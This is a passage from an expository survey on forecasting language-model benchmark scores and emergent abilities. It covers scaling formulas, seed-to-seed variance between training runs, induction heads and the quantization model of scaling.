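This is almost the formula that OpenAI used for HumanEval, except that it takes the logarithm of the average accuracy instead of averaging the logarithms for individual problems. It gives an S-shaped curve of accuracy against the logarithm of compute. If α is 0.25 and corrected accuracy starts at 10%, successive tenfold increases in compute raise it to 27%, 48%, 66% and 79%. The gains grow until accuracy reaches about 37% and shrink afterwards.

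To test the formula, Krajewski and colleagues fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times that compute. They fitted only runs that scored at least 5 percentage points above chance, because lower scores were noisy. The table gives the average error for seven of the twelve benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Error in percentage points | Relative error |
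|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| ARC Challenge | Harder school science | 0.7 | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag | Continuing a passage | 3.0 | 3.7% |
| TriviaQA | Factual recall | 2.6 | 6.2% |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.7 | 5.1% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 5.6 | 9.7% |
| LBPP | Harder programming | 1.5 | 13.4% |

Across all twelve benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 percentage points, or 4.7% in relative terms. A more flexible formula with a bend in it had a slightly higher average error of 2.5 points, although it was more accurate on six of them.

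Krajewski and colleagues also compared this direct method with the more common two-stage one, which predicts loss from compute and then accuracy from that loss. The direct formula's average relative error in this comparison was 2.0%, lower than in the test above, while two versions of the two-stage method had errors of 6.4% and 6.7%. They attribute the difference to compounding errors. For example, if accuracy changes by 40 points for each unit of loss, an error of 0.05 in the loss forecast adds 2 points to the second stage's own error.

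Earlier researchers had preferred to go through the loss because it lets them compare models with different mixtures of size and data. With a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters and a fixed recipe, compute alone determines both, so a forecaster loses little by skipping the loss. For other ratios, Krajewski and colleagues borrowed the form of the Chinchilla loss formula without its floor:

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

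The researchers kept the runs that used the most compute and those with 160 tokens per parameter out of the fit. The average relative error on these runs was 6.4%. Leaving out the floor assumes that a model with unlimited resources would answer every question correctly. Some benchmarks contain ambiguous or mislabelled questions, so the researchers also offer a version with a lower ceiling.

Another formula covers repeated attempts at programming problems. For a given model, the negative logarithm of the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds fell roughly as a power of k, and it fell faster for models trained with more compute. The formula combining attempts and training compute had an average relative error of 7.9% on HumanEval results not used to fit it. Forecasts for coding tests therefore need to state both the number of attempts and the training compute.

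### How both results can hold

Lourie, Hu and Cho found most benchmarks irregular, while the Apple study found all twelve predictable, partly because the two studies counted different things as regular. Lourie, Hu and Cho classed S-shaped curves as irregular, but the Apple formula produces S-shaped curves and can follow them if the small models have already left the flat part at the bottom.

The choice of tasks probably matters more. Krajewski and colleagues used twelve popular benchmarks on which their models clearly improved, and they dropped the runs near chance. The 46 tasks came from a broader collection, and near-chance results make a trend hard to see. The Apple results also show how easily a benchmark can stop being predictable. When the researchers trained a second series of models on C4 alone, performance on code and mathematics stayed at chance. Scores rose more than 10 points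 above chance on only eight tasks, and the formula was fitted to those eight.

They also varied fewer things at once, since each curve came from one data mixture, one training recipe and one way of posing the questions. This explains the contrast with the HellaSwag and CoQA results, where the comparison between two training sets changed with the validation text. It cannot fully explain the 39% figure, because many tasks were irregular even when the training and validation data were held fixed. Fitting the Apple formula to all 46 tasks would be a direct test.

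Together, the two studies support predicting a benchmark score about one order of magnitude ahead in compute if several smaller models already score well above chance and nothing else changes. They are much less useful for a test that all the smaller models fail, which is often the test a developer or regulator most wants to know about. Krajewski and colleagues report that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a compute threshold that varies by task. They found these thresholds by comparing forecasts with results they already had, so a forecaster cannot know the threshold for a new test in advance.

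Another limit is scale, since the largest Apple run used about 4 × 10²² operations, roughly a twenty-fifth of the compute of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The formulas also describe models straight after pretraining, before midtraining and reinforcement learning, which can change scores by far more than these forecasting errors, as the Olmo results showed.

### Equal loss on the same data

Even if nobody can predict a benchmark score from the loss in advance, the loss may still show which of two models is better. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, examined more than 6,000 checkpoints to find out what determines how well a model's loss on general text carries over to its loss on test questions. They fitted this relation:

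L_test = K(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

The two E terms are the lowest losses that models trained on the given data can reach, one on the general text and the other on the test. K and κ are fitted constants. The researchers then changed one part of the training set-up at a time and checked whether the new models stayed on the same curve.

Changing the training data moved the curve substantially, while changing the tokeniser or the architecture moved it only slightly. Model size, the length of text the model reads at once and the optimiser settings had almost no effect. The architectures included transformers, such as Llama, and Mamba, which processes text quite differently. The table compares models of about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, and the Pile version leaves out copyrighted text.

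| Training data | Model | Average loss on general text | Average loss on test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| The Pile, uncopyrighted | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile, uncopyrighted | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |

The Llama model trained on FineWeb-Edu and the one trained on C4 have the same average loss on general text, but their losses on the test answers differ by 0.74. Llama and Mamba models trained on the same data differ by at most 0.16 on those answers. The models trained on the Pile have the lowest loss on general text but do worse on the tests than those trained on FineWeb-Edu.

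"Ability" here means the loss on the right answer, not accuracy. Two models with the same loss can differ in accuracy, through the mechanism that Schaeffer and colleagues described. Mamba's loss on ARC Challenge followed the fitted curve closely even though its accuracy never rose above chance. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also name possible exceptions, including using the same parameters for a model's first and last layers, and building up a model's layers gradually during training. Another group had found that building up layers gradually changes how loss translates into accuracy.

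In their 2026 study of small models, Lourie and colleagues call this relation the perplexity-capability correspondence (perplexity is the exponential of the loss). They checked it by measuring the accuracy of the two transformer versions compared in their scaling experiments. On several easy benchmarks, both versions followed the same trend, so models with equal loss had similar accuracy regardless of version.

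This is compatible with the 39% result because the correspondence doesn't require the trend to be smooth or even upward. If accuracy rises, falls and rises again as loss declines, two models with the same loss can still have the same accuracy. A developer choosing between architectures can therefore pick the one that reaches a given loss with less compute, even without being able to predict the score at that loss.

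Lourie and colleagues say that loss "fully captures capability" when the data stay fixed, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. Their own check tested small models on tasks chosen because such models could make progress on them. Models with similar overall accuracy can also answer individual questions differently, as van der Wal and colleagues found among models that differed only in seed.

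The correspondence no longer holds when the data change, which Lourie and colleagues regard as perhaps the most important limitation of small-scale experiments. A team choosing between datasets can't rely on the loss and has no dependable curve for benchmark scores, so it needs another measure, such as the probability a model assigns to correct written answers, which the Olmo 3 team used.

### Learning to extrapolate from past runs

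If no single formula fits all tasks, a forecaster can try to learn the shapes of the curves from earlier training runs. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small, 19.5-million-parameter neural network to predict how a language model's accuracy on a task will change over the rest of its training run.

The network receives the accuracies so far, the amount of compute used between successive measurements, and the probabilities that the language model currently gives to 256,000 individual tokens of validation text. Hu and colleagues included the token probabilities because two models can have the same average loss even when one is moderately good on all tokens and the other is very good on some and poor on others. The network outputs a range of likely accuracies at a chosen later point.

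For training, they used public checkpoints from DataDecide, covering 24 datasets and six model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion parameters. With 66 tasks for each of the 144 runs, this gave 9,504 accuracy curves. They then tested the network on runs excluded from training, giving it the first 20% of each run as input and having it predict the remaining 80%.

The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic formula, an S-shaped curve that predicts accuracy from average loss. Hu and colleagues gave the formula an advantage by supplying the true loss at each later point, which the network did not get. The network was also better at predicting which of two runs would end with the higher score on a task. It was right in 76.6% of cases, compared with 63.7% for the formula and 50% for guessing. The ranges that the network gave as 80% likely to contain the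 true accuracy did so 77.6% of the time.

About 90% of the improvement came from replacing the formula with a network that took the earlier accuracies as input. Individual token probabilities accounted for the rest, and average probabilities added nothing. This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation, since past scores on a test reflect how much probability the model gives the wrong options, and average loss on general text does not.

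The network's advantage held on unfamiliar models, which included Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model that is only partly a transformer. The logistic formula's error on these models was about four times its error on runs that differed from the training runs only in seed. Hu and colleagues also withheld 13 of the tasks from training, and the network still predicted them better than logistic curves fitted to those tasks.

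An error of about 2 points is less impressive on tasks where accuracy hardly changes. Always guessing a task's average accuracy in the training runs gave errors of 2.4 to 8.8 points on the main benchmarks. The network reduced this error from 6.6 points to 0.5 on HellaSwag, but only from 7.0 to 5.3 on BoolQ, so some tasks remain hard to predict even when the predictor doesn't assume a fixed formula.

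The method also predicts the end of a run from its first fifth, which is a different problem from the one OpenAI or the Apple researchers studied. The prediction spans a fivefold increase in compute, and the developer must already have paid for the first fifth. Hu and colleagues tested only tasks in which the model chooses between given answers, and they caution that accuracy may develop differently when a model has to write its own.

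## Sudden abilities and the role of chance between training runs

Benchmarks are hardest to forecast when every small model scores near chance. Sometimes a larger model does much better. Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether such jumps are real, whether the scoring creates them, and how much they depend on random variation in training.

### The claim that abilities appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. On a graph of score against model size, the score stays near chance up to some threshold size and then rises well above chance. By this definition, nobody could have forecast an emergent ability by extending the curve from the smaller models. The paper collects dozens of examples from published results, some of which appear below with the scale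 at which each ability first appeared.

| Ability | Model family | Training compute | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers with written working, after extra training | LaMDA | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ | 40 million |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² | 13 billion |
| Benefiting from step-by-step reasoning on mathematics problems | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10²³ | 68 billion |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
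| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

The last example shows how easily people can misread a failure. GPT-3 scored no better than chance on that test even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be why. Google's PaLM later passed the test without the major architectural changes they had proposed.

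Wei and colleagues thought the thresholds could vary. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while GPT-3 and LaMDA models at least twice its size did not. Better training data may explain the difference. A threshold therefore applies to one family of models, and it is usually measured from a single trained model at each size.

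### Whether the scoring creates the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a test counts an answer as correct only if every token matches. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, an answer of L tokens is fully correct with probability

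accuracy ≈ p^L

The table applies this formula to answers of 5 and 20 tokens.

| Accuracy per token | 5-token answer fully correct | 20-token answer fully correct | Expected wrong tokens out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% | 6 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.2% | 4 |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 2 |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 1 |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 0.2 |

When per-token accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the model improves a great deal, but its score on 20-token answers hardly moves. An increase from 90% to 99% raises the score from 12% to 82%. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the ability had appeared suddenly. The number of wrong tokens, in the last column, falls steadily throughout.

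A small test exaggerates the effect. A model that gets each token right 70% of the time gets about one 20-token answer in 1,250 right, so it has a 92% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test and appearing to lack the ability completely.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation by having GPT-3 models of four sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy jumped with model size when the answer had four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens had to change to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly. With many more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. Accuracy also fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts, although errors in real answers are not independent.

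To see how common the problem was, they turned to BIG-Bench and a published score for suddenness:

suddenness = ±(highest score − lowest score) / √median[(yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²]

Here yᵢ is the result for the i-th model in order of size, and the sign is positive if the highest result comes from a larger model than the lowest. Results of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 80 have a suddenness of 78, while five evenly spaced results from 2 to 80 have a suddenness of 4. Of the 39 metrics in BIG-Bench, at most five showed possible emergence. In a separate list that a researcher compiled by hand, exact match and picking the right option in a multiple-choice question accounted for more than 92% of the claimed cases. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tasks used those two metrics.

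Researchers have deliberately produced apparent jumps in ability by changing how they score a model. An image classifier that improved smoothly with size appeared to gain an ability suddenly when they gave it credit only for classifying every image in a set correctly.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answer improved among small models whose scores stayed flat. But they thought exact-match scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occurred in classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring is all-or-nothing too. For LaMDA, the jumps they examined disappeared under the Brier score, a gradual measure. However, the 2024 study of multiple-choice tests showed that a gradual measure can still be hard to forecast.

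The 2023 paper states that it does not rule out real emergence, and it leaves open which metric people should care about. A user who needs a correct sum gains little from an answer with 18 of its 20 digits right, so forecasters still have reason to predict exact-match scores. The formula lets them do so from per-token accuracy, as long as that accuracy changes smoothly from one model to the next.

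### Hundreds of runs of the same small model

That condition can fail because two models of the same size, trained on the same data, can turn out very differently. Researchers usually train only one model per size, so they never see this. Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers hundreds of times from different seeds in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025, revised February 2026).

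In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote each answer from the last digit to the first, with labels marking which digits belonged together. The researchers varied the number of layers in one series and the width of the layers in another, with 200 seeds at each size.

The smallest models all failed. At three layers in one series, or two attention heads per layer in the other, some runs suddenly did very well while most still failed. At many of the larger sizes, the results were also bimodal, with a low group, a high group and few runs in between.

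Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if it got more than 20% of the 40-digit sums exactly right. As the models grew, both the share of successful runs and the average score of those runs rose gradually, except between two and three layers. The most common score, however, stayed low until successes outnumbered failures, then jumped. Someone who trained one model at each size would most likely see this jump, even though the chance of success had changed only a little.

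A second task, counting from one number to another, shows how much the apparent trend depends on luck. The researchers trained models with 250 random seeds at each size on sequences of up to 30 numbers, then tested them on sequences of 60. With the same data and hyperparameters, the score for seed 93 stayed low and then jumped as the models grew, while the score for seed 205 rose almost in a straight line. Models of different sizes start from different parameters even when they share a seed number, so each curve is a series of independent draws.

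On the counting task, the average score fell as models got wider over part of the range, then rose again. It fell because a smaller share of runs succeeded, while the average score among successful runs kept rising. Other researchers have seen similar U-shaped curves in large language models, but nobody has shown that those have the same cause.

Scoring by exact match could make gradual differences look like two groups, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous measure. For each answer, they took the lowest probability the model gave to any correct token, then averaged these values over the test. They preferred this to the average loss because a single wrong digit makes a sum wrong but barely changes an average over 40 digits. The two groups remained, most clearly in addition.

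### The test on language models

Zhao and colleagues also ran a test closer to what people want language models to do than adding 40-digit numbers. They used MMLU and two published Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained all the parameters on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions. For each mixture, they used 80 different random resets of the smaller model and, according to an appendix, 20 of the larger one.

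When multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the training mixture, the 0.5-billion-parameter models split into two groups on MMLU. The split persisted when the researchers measured loss on the answers instead of accuracy. In some other settings, groups were visible in the answer loss but not in accuracy, particularly among weak models trained on a 5% mixture and among the larger models. Training loss formed a single smooth peak across the 80 seeds, so nobody could have predicted the split on MMLU from its spread.

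These models all started from the same trained network, so they are not independent pretraining runs. Chance affected only the reset layers and the training that followed. MMLU requires knowledge and the ability to pick an answer in the expected format, and the researchers attribute the sudden improvement to the format. Resetting the last layers may well disrupt that ability while leaving much of the knowledge in place. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about how models learn to answer multiple-choice questions than about how they acquire the knowledge being tested.

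A third experiment trained models from scratch to turn statements into questions, though on artificial English sentences. Given "The dog that can't bark does run", a model that follows English grammar moves the main verb's auxiliary and produces "Does the dog that can't bark run?" A model that has learned a simpler rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, which gives an ungrammatical question here. The training questions fitted both rules, while other sentences in the data favoured one or the other.

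With 80 seeds at each setting, three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy on test sentences that distinguish the rules. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger models had enough capacity to apply a rule consistently, but which rule they learned still depended on chance. Some runs learned the simpler rule even when all the informative training sentences favoured the grammatical one.

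### What happens in full pretraining runs

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence on real text in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, using the same fifty pretraining runs as van der Wal and colleagues. In one test, a model is given a sequence of numbers followed by the start of a repetition, and has to predict the next number. Some of the small models had not learned to do this by the end of training, while others of the same size had. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs of each size succeeded.

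On three other tasks, larger models also learned more often and earlier on average. The timing varied between seeds, and Baherwani and colleagues trace this variation to when certain attention patterns form. Every run began from its own random parameters, so the limitation of the Qwen experiment does not apply. But ten runs per size give only a rough estimate of a success rate, the main tests used a single example each, and the largest model had 410 million parameters.

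The same runs looked stable when van der Wal and colleagues examined whole benchmarks. Only the two runs with loss spikes had an accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. A benchmark with hundreds of questions draws on many separate skills, so a run that fails to learn one may learn another, and its average score hardly changes. On several harder benchmarks, every model scored at chance, so the scores couldn't show differences between runs.

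Loss varies even less. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of about 0.008 in the final loss of models with 300 million parameters, based on five runs that differed in both initial parameters and data order. *Physics of Language Models* (2025), by contrast, describes eight runs of a larger model, with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, in which accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly between seeds even when the data order was fixed. Loss on Wikipedia text and scores on HellaSwag, a passage-completion test, were relatively stable. Eight runs are too few to tell whether the varying results fall into two distinct groups or are just widely spread.

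### How the two earlier positions change

These results weaken the idea that a model gains an ability when it reaches a particular size. In the addition experiments, some runs succeeded at sizes where most failed, and the reverse also happened. Researchers therefore need several runs at each size to show that small models lack an ability, and the examples published in 2022 seldom had more than one.

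The results still support part of the original claim, since no run succeeded below a minimum capacity and successful runs appeared abruptly above it. In the counting task, every one-layer model, regardless of width, handled sequences of the training length almost perfectly but failed on longer ones. A forecaster who has only models below the minimum capacity has no nonzero success rate to extrapolate.

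The results also limit the argument about metrics. In these experiments, the two groups stayed separate even on a continuous measure, so scoring cannot be the whole explanation. The formula p^L can turn a small difference in per-token accuracy into a large difference in score, but it does not explain why runs with the same data and size differ so much. The argument still holds for cases such as GPT-3's arithmetic, where partial credit revealed steady progress. Its broader point that gradual change can produce a jump also fits the new results, in which the chance of success changes gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues allowed that some abilities might appear abruptly while others only seem to.

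Neither explanation lets a forecaster predict which one will apply to a new test. Scoring with partial credit can show whether small models are making progress that exact-match scoring misses, and repeating the training run can show whether the results split into groups.

### Forecasting a score when runs can fail

If runs fall into two groups, the expected score at size N is

expected score = p(N)·s(N) + (1 − p(N))·f(N)

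where p is the chance that a run succeeds, s the average score of successful runs and f the average score of failed ones. The table gives an imaginary example in which failed runs always score 2%.

| Model size | Chance of success | Score if successful | Expected score | Most likely result of one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% | 7.8% | 2% |
| 2 | 25% | 65% | 17.8% | 2% |
| 3 | 45% | 70% | 32.6% | 2% |
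| 4 | 70% | 75% | 53.1% | 75% |
| 5 | 90% | 80% | 72.2% | 80% |

A forecaster who trains one model at each of the first three sizes has a 37% chance of seeing all three fail. The three models would then each score 2%, which suggests a score of 2% at size 4, but a model of that size has a 70% chance of scoring 75%.

If many teams each trained one model at each of the five sizes, 59% of them would see a single jump from failure to success. These teams would disagree about where the jump happens, since it could fall between any two neighbouring sizes. Another 39% would see at least one larger model fail after a smaller one had succeeded, and might blame the data or the hyperparameters.

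The expected score is a better summary of the trend, but it can mislead a developer who will train only one large model. At size 3 the expected score is 32.6%, but no run scores near that, and a model has a 45% chance of passing a threshold of 50%. On another test where every run scores close to 32.6%, the expected score would be the same, but the chance of passing would be almost zero. A forecast should therefore give the probability of success and the likely scores for success and failure, along with the expected score.

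Estimating that probability takes more runs than most researchers make. If the true chance is 10%, they need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Ten failures in ten runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 26%. This matters most for abilities a developer hopes a model will not have, because one small model's failure on the test is weak evidence about the next run, even at the same size.

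Such repetition is practical with small models, since each of the addition runs finished within six hours on one graphics processor. A forecaster could estimate p and s separately at several sizes and extend both curves, although the evidence so far shows only how they behave within the range of sizes already trained. The dip in the counting task shows that the chance of success need not keep rising. A developer also cannot check a forecast of 70% with one large training run, since either outcome is compatible with it. The developer would need many such forecasts, across different abilities and models, to see whether about 70% of them come true.

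## Predicting when an ability will form during a training run

A developer who can afford only one large run cannot repeat it to estimate a success rate, but can examine the model while it trains. If an ability depends on internal parts that form earlier, detecting them could give advance warning of the ability. Researchers have tested this idea mainly on the induction head, a small mechanism that lets a language model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text.

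### How an induction head works

A transformer represents every token in a text by a vector, a list of numbers that each layer updates. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from one position in the text to another. From the vector at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors, called a query, a key and a value. At position i, the head gives position j the weight

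aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

Here q is the query, k is the key and d is their length. The sum runs over all positions up to i, so the weights add up to 1. The head's output at position i is the weighted average of the values. The full table of weights for a text is the head's attention pattern.

An induction head works together with a second head in an earlier layer. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" has just come up again:

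1. The earlier head, called a previous-token head, has already copied information from each token to the next position. The vector at "Dursley" therefore records that "Mrs" came before it.
2. At the new "Mrs", the induction head's query matches the keys of positions that followed an earlier "Mrs", so most of its weight goes to "Dursley".
3. The head copies that token forward, which raises the probability of "Dursley" as the next token.

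The rule works for any pair of tokens, even pairs that never occurred together in the training data. Researchers therefore test for it with a random sequence of tokens repeated twice, so that memorised phrases can't help. A head's prefix-matching score is the average weight it gives to the token it should copy.

### The abrupt change early in training

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training at the AI company Anthropic. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly while the model became much better at using earlier text. Olsson and colleagues measured this improvement by subtracting the loss on the 500th token of a passage from the loss on the 50th. The difference rose from below 0.15 before the change to about 0.4 after it, where it stayed for the rest of training at all model sizes.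 A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th, as a geometric mean.

The change happened between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, within the first few per cent of a large model's training. It left a small bump in the training loss, the only place where the curve did not flatten steadily. Some predictions got worse. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

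To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues modified the architecture so that a head could mix each token's key with the key of the token before it. This removed the need for a separate previous-token head. With the modification, one-layer models went through the change, which they otherwise never did, and deeper models went through it earlier. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all the benefit of earlier text.

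The evidence is weaker for the largest models because Olsson and colleagues did not run the removal test on them and had only about 15 checkpoints for some. Other mechanisms that combine heads from different layers might form at the same time and account for part of the improvement.

### Random arrival and the attention patterns behind it

Other abilities form less regularly, and their timing varies with the random seed, as Baherwani and colleagues found in the fifty Pythia runs. Besides repeating a sequence of numbers, their tasks included continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

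To find out what had changed, they compared the last checkpoint without an ability and the first one with it. They ran the same prompt through both models and replaced the attention pattern of one head at a time in the earlier model with the pattern from the later model, leaving the parameters unchanged. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right answer. Replacing the patterns of the top 16 heads together recovered most of the ability. In the number task, one of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token that should come next, much as in an induction head.

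The rest of the earlier model could evidently already use the information once the attention heads supplied it. But the method needs the later checkpoint, so it can explain how an ability formed but not forecast when one will. Baherwani and colleagues also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to measure the recovery.

They say the ability appeared abruptly because the probability of the right answer stayed close to zero and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. For most of the run, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, too far apart to tell whether the change took ten steps or several hundred. Plotting the probability itself can also hide steady progress that plotting its logarithm would reveal, since an increase from 0.0001 to 0.01 is barely visible on a scale from 0 to 1.

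In the copying task, the jump also came at different steps for different prompts in the same model, so the ability did not form at one definite moment. A forecaster therefore has to specify which prompts count before predicting when an ability will form. The model still used some of the same heads across prompts. When Baherwani and colleagues compared the top-16 lists for pairs of prompts, 23% of the heads in either list appeared in both, compared with about 5% by chance.

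### What makes an attention pattern hard to learn

Nobody knows the correct attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues also built artificial tasks where they knew it. In one, the model reads a row of random bits and must produce a new row of the same length. Each new bit is the parity of the input bits at a few chosen positions, so it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. The positions stay fixed during a training run. If a new bit depends on three input bits and the model attends to only two of them, the model can do no better than guess, so it gets no reward for a nearly correct pattern.

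The table shows what the models had learned after 10,000 steps, along with the number of ways to choose the input bits for one new bit.

| Input bits | Bits needed for each answer | Possible choices | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Any number | 70 at most | Learned |
| 16 | 3 | 560 | Learned |
| 16 | 8 | 12,870 | Almost no progress |
| 32 | 1 | 32 | Learned |
| 32 | 16 | 601 million | Not learned |
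| 32 | 32 | 1 | Learned |

Patterns involving about half the bits were the hardest, probably because there are so many of them to choose from. The parity calculation itself was easy. When the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct positions, a model learned the task with 8 of 16 bits in under 1,000 steps.

The second task had a simple pattern but a variable context length. Each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours, so the model only has to attend to three adjacent cells in the previous row. Longer rows still delayed learning, and with 512 cells the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. With the same bonus, they began to improve after about 100 steps regardless of row length.

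Models with more attention heads learned both tasks better. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a pattern separately, so a model with more heads has more chances to find the right one. That would help explain why larger language models acquire abilities earlier. In both tasks, though, the relevant positions are fixed in advance, while an induction head has to find them from the text's content. The researchers caution that patterns that depend on content may behave differently.

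### How sudden gains can add up to a smooth loss curve

If abilities arrive in jumps, the smoothness of the loss needs an explanation. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a network's knowledge consists of many separate skills, which they call quanta. A network learns each skill abruptly and the most frequently used ones first. The model also assumes that the frequency of use follows a power law. The k-th most common skill is needed for a share of tokens

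pₖ = k^−(α+1) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose the loss on tokens that need a skill is b before the network learns the skill and a afterwards. Once the network has learned the n most common skills, its average loss is

L(n) = a + (b − a) Σₖ₌ₙ₊₁^∞ pₖ ≈ a + (b − a) n^−α / (αZ)

If the number of skills a network can hold is proportional to its parameter count N, the loss above a falls as N^−α. If the amount of text D is the limit, the network learns only the skills with enough examples, so the number of skills learned, n, grows as D^(1/(α+1)) and the loss above a falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). In both cases the loss follows a smooth scaling law.

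In the following example, α = 1, and each skill lowers the loss on its own tokens from 3 to 1.

| Skills learned | Tokens that need a skill not yet learned | Average loss | Drop in average loss from the latest skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 1.784 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.8% | 1.116 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.60% | 1.012 | 0.00012 |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 1.001 | 0.0000012 |

Learning the hundredth skill completely changes the network's behaviour on the tokens where that skill applies, but it lowers the average loss by only about one part in 10,000, so nobody could tell from the loss curve when the network learned it. Induction heads are an exception because repetition is so common in text that learning to use it leaves a visible bump in the curve.

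Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on toy datasets. For language models, they used gradients to sort the models' predictions into skills, and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly followed a power law with the expected exponent. One of the skills they identified in Pythia models was continuing a numbered list, which Baherwani and colleagues later saw form abruptly.

However, a smooth curve is not strong evidence for this explanation. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives power-law behaviour from a different assumption, that the barriers a network must cross to reach new skills follow an exponential distribution. The simple derivation above also requires the data exponent to be smaller than the parameter exponent. That holds for the original Chinchilla constants (0.28 for data and 0.34 for parameters) but not for the re-fit by Besiroglu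 and colleagues (0.37 and 0.35).

Even if the quantisation model is right, it predicts only the order in which skills form, not the training step at which each one forms. Pythia models of different sizes were trained on the same kind of text, so each skill was equally common in the training data for every size, but the same skill still formed at different steps in different sizes.

### Predicting the timing from the training settings

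For induction heads, a forecaster can make a rough prediction before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the number of passages in each batch, B, and the number of tokens in each passage, C. They found that the heads begin to form after about

U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

updates. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, across models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters and batches of about 500 to 2 million tokens.

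A correlation over such a wide range still allows large errors for a single model. The Pythia models were trained on batches of 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens each. For that batch size, the formula predicts that induction heads will form after about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports that five Pythia models had no induction heads at 1.07 billion tokens and strong ones at 2.1 billion. The formula's prediction is therefore too early by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6.

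The formula leaves out model size because Aoyama and colleagues found that it had no significant effect. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models learned earlier, but they measured when the model's most likely next token became the right one, whereas Aoyama and colleagues used attention weights to measure when the head formed. A head can form before its output is strong enough to outweigh the rest of the model. In the example that Aoyama and colleagues show, correct predictions came slightly after the head formed. Model size probably matters more for when predictions become correct, and for tasks that need several heads.

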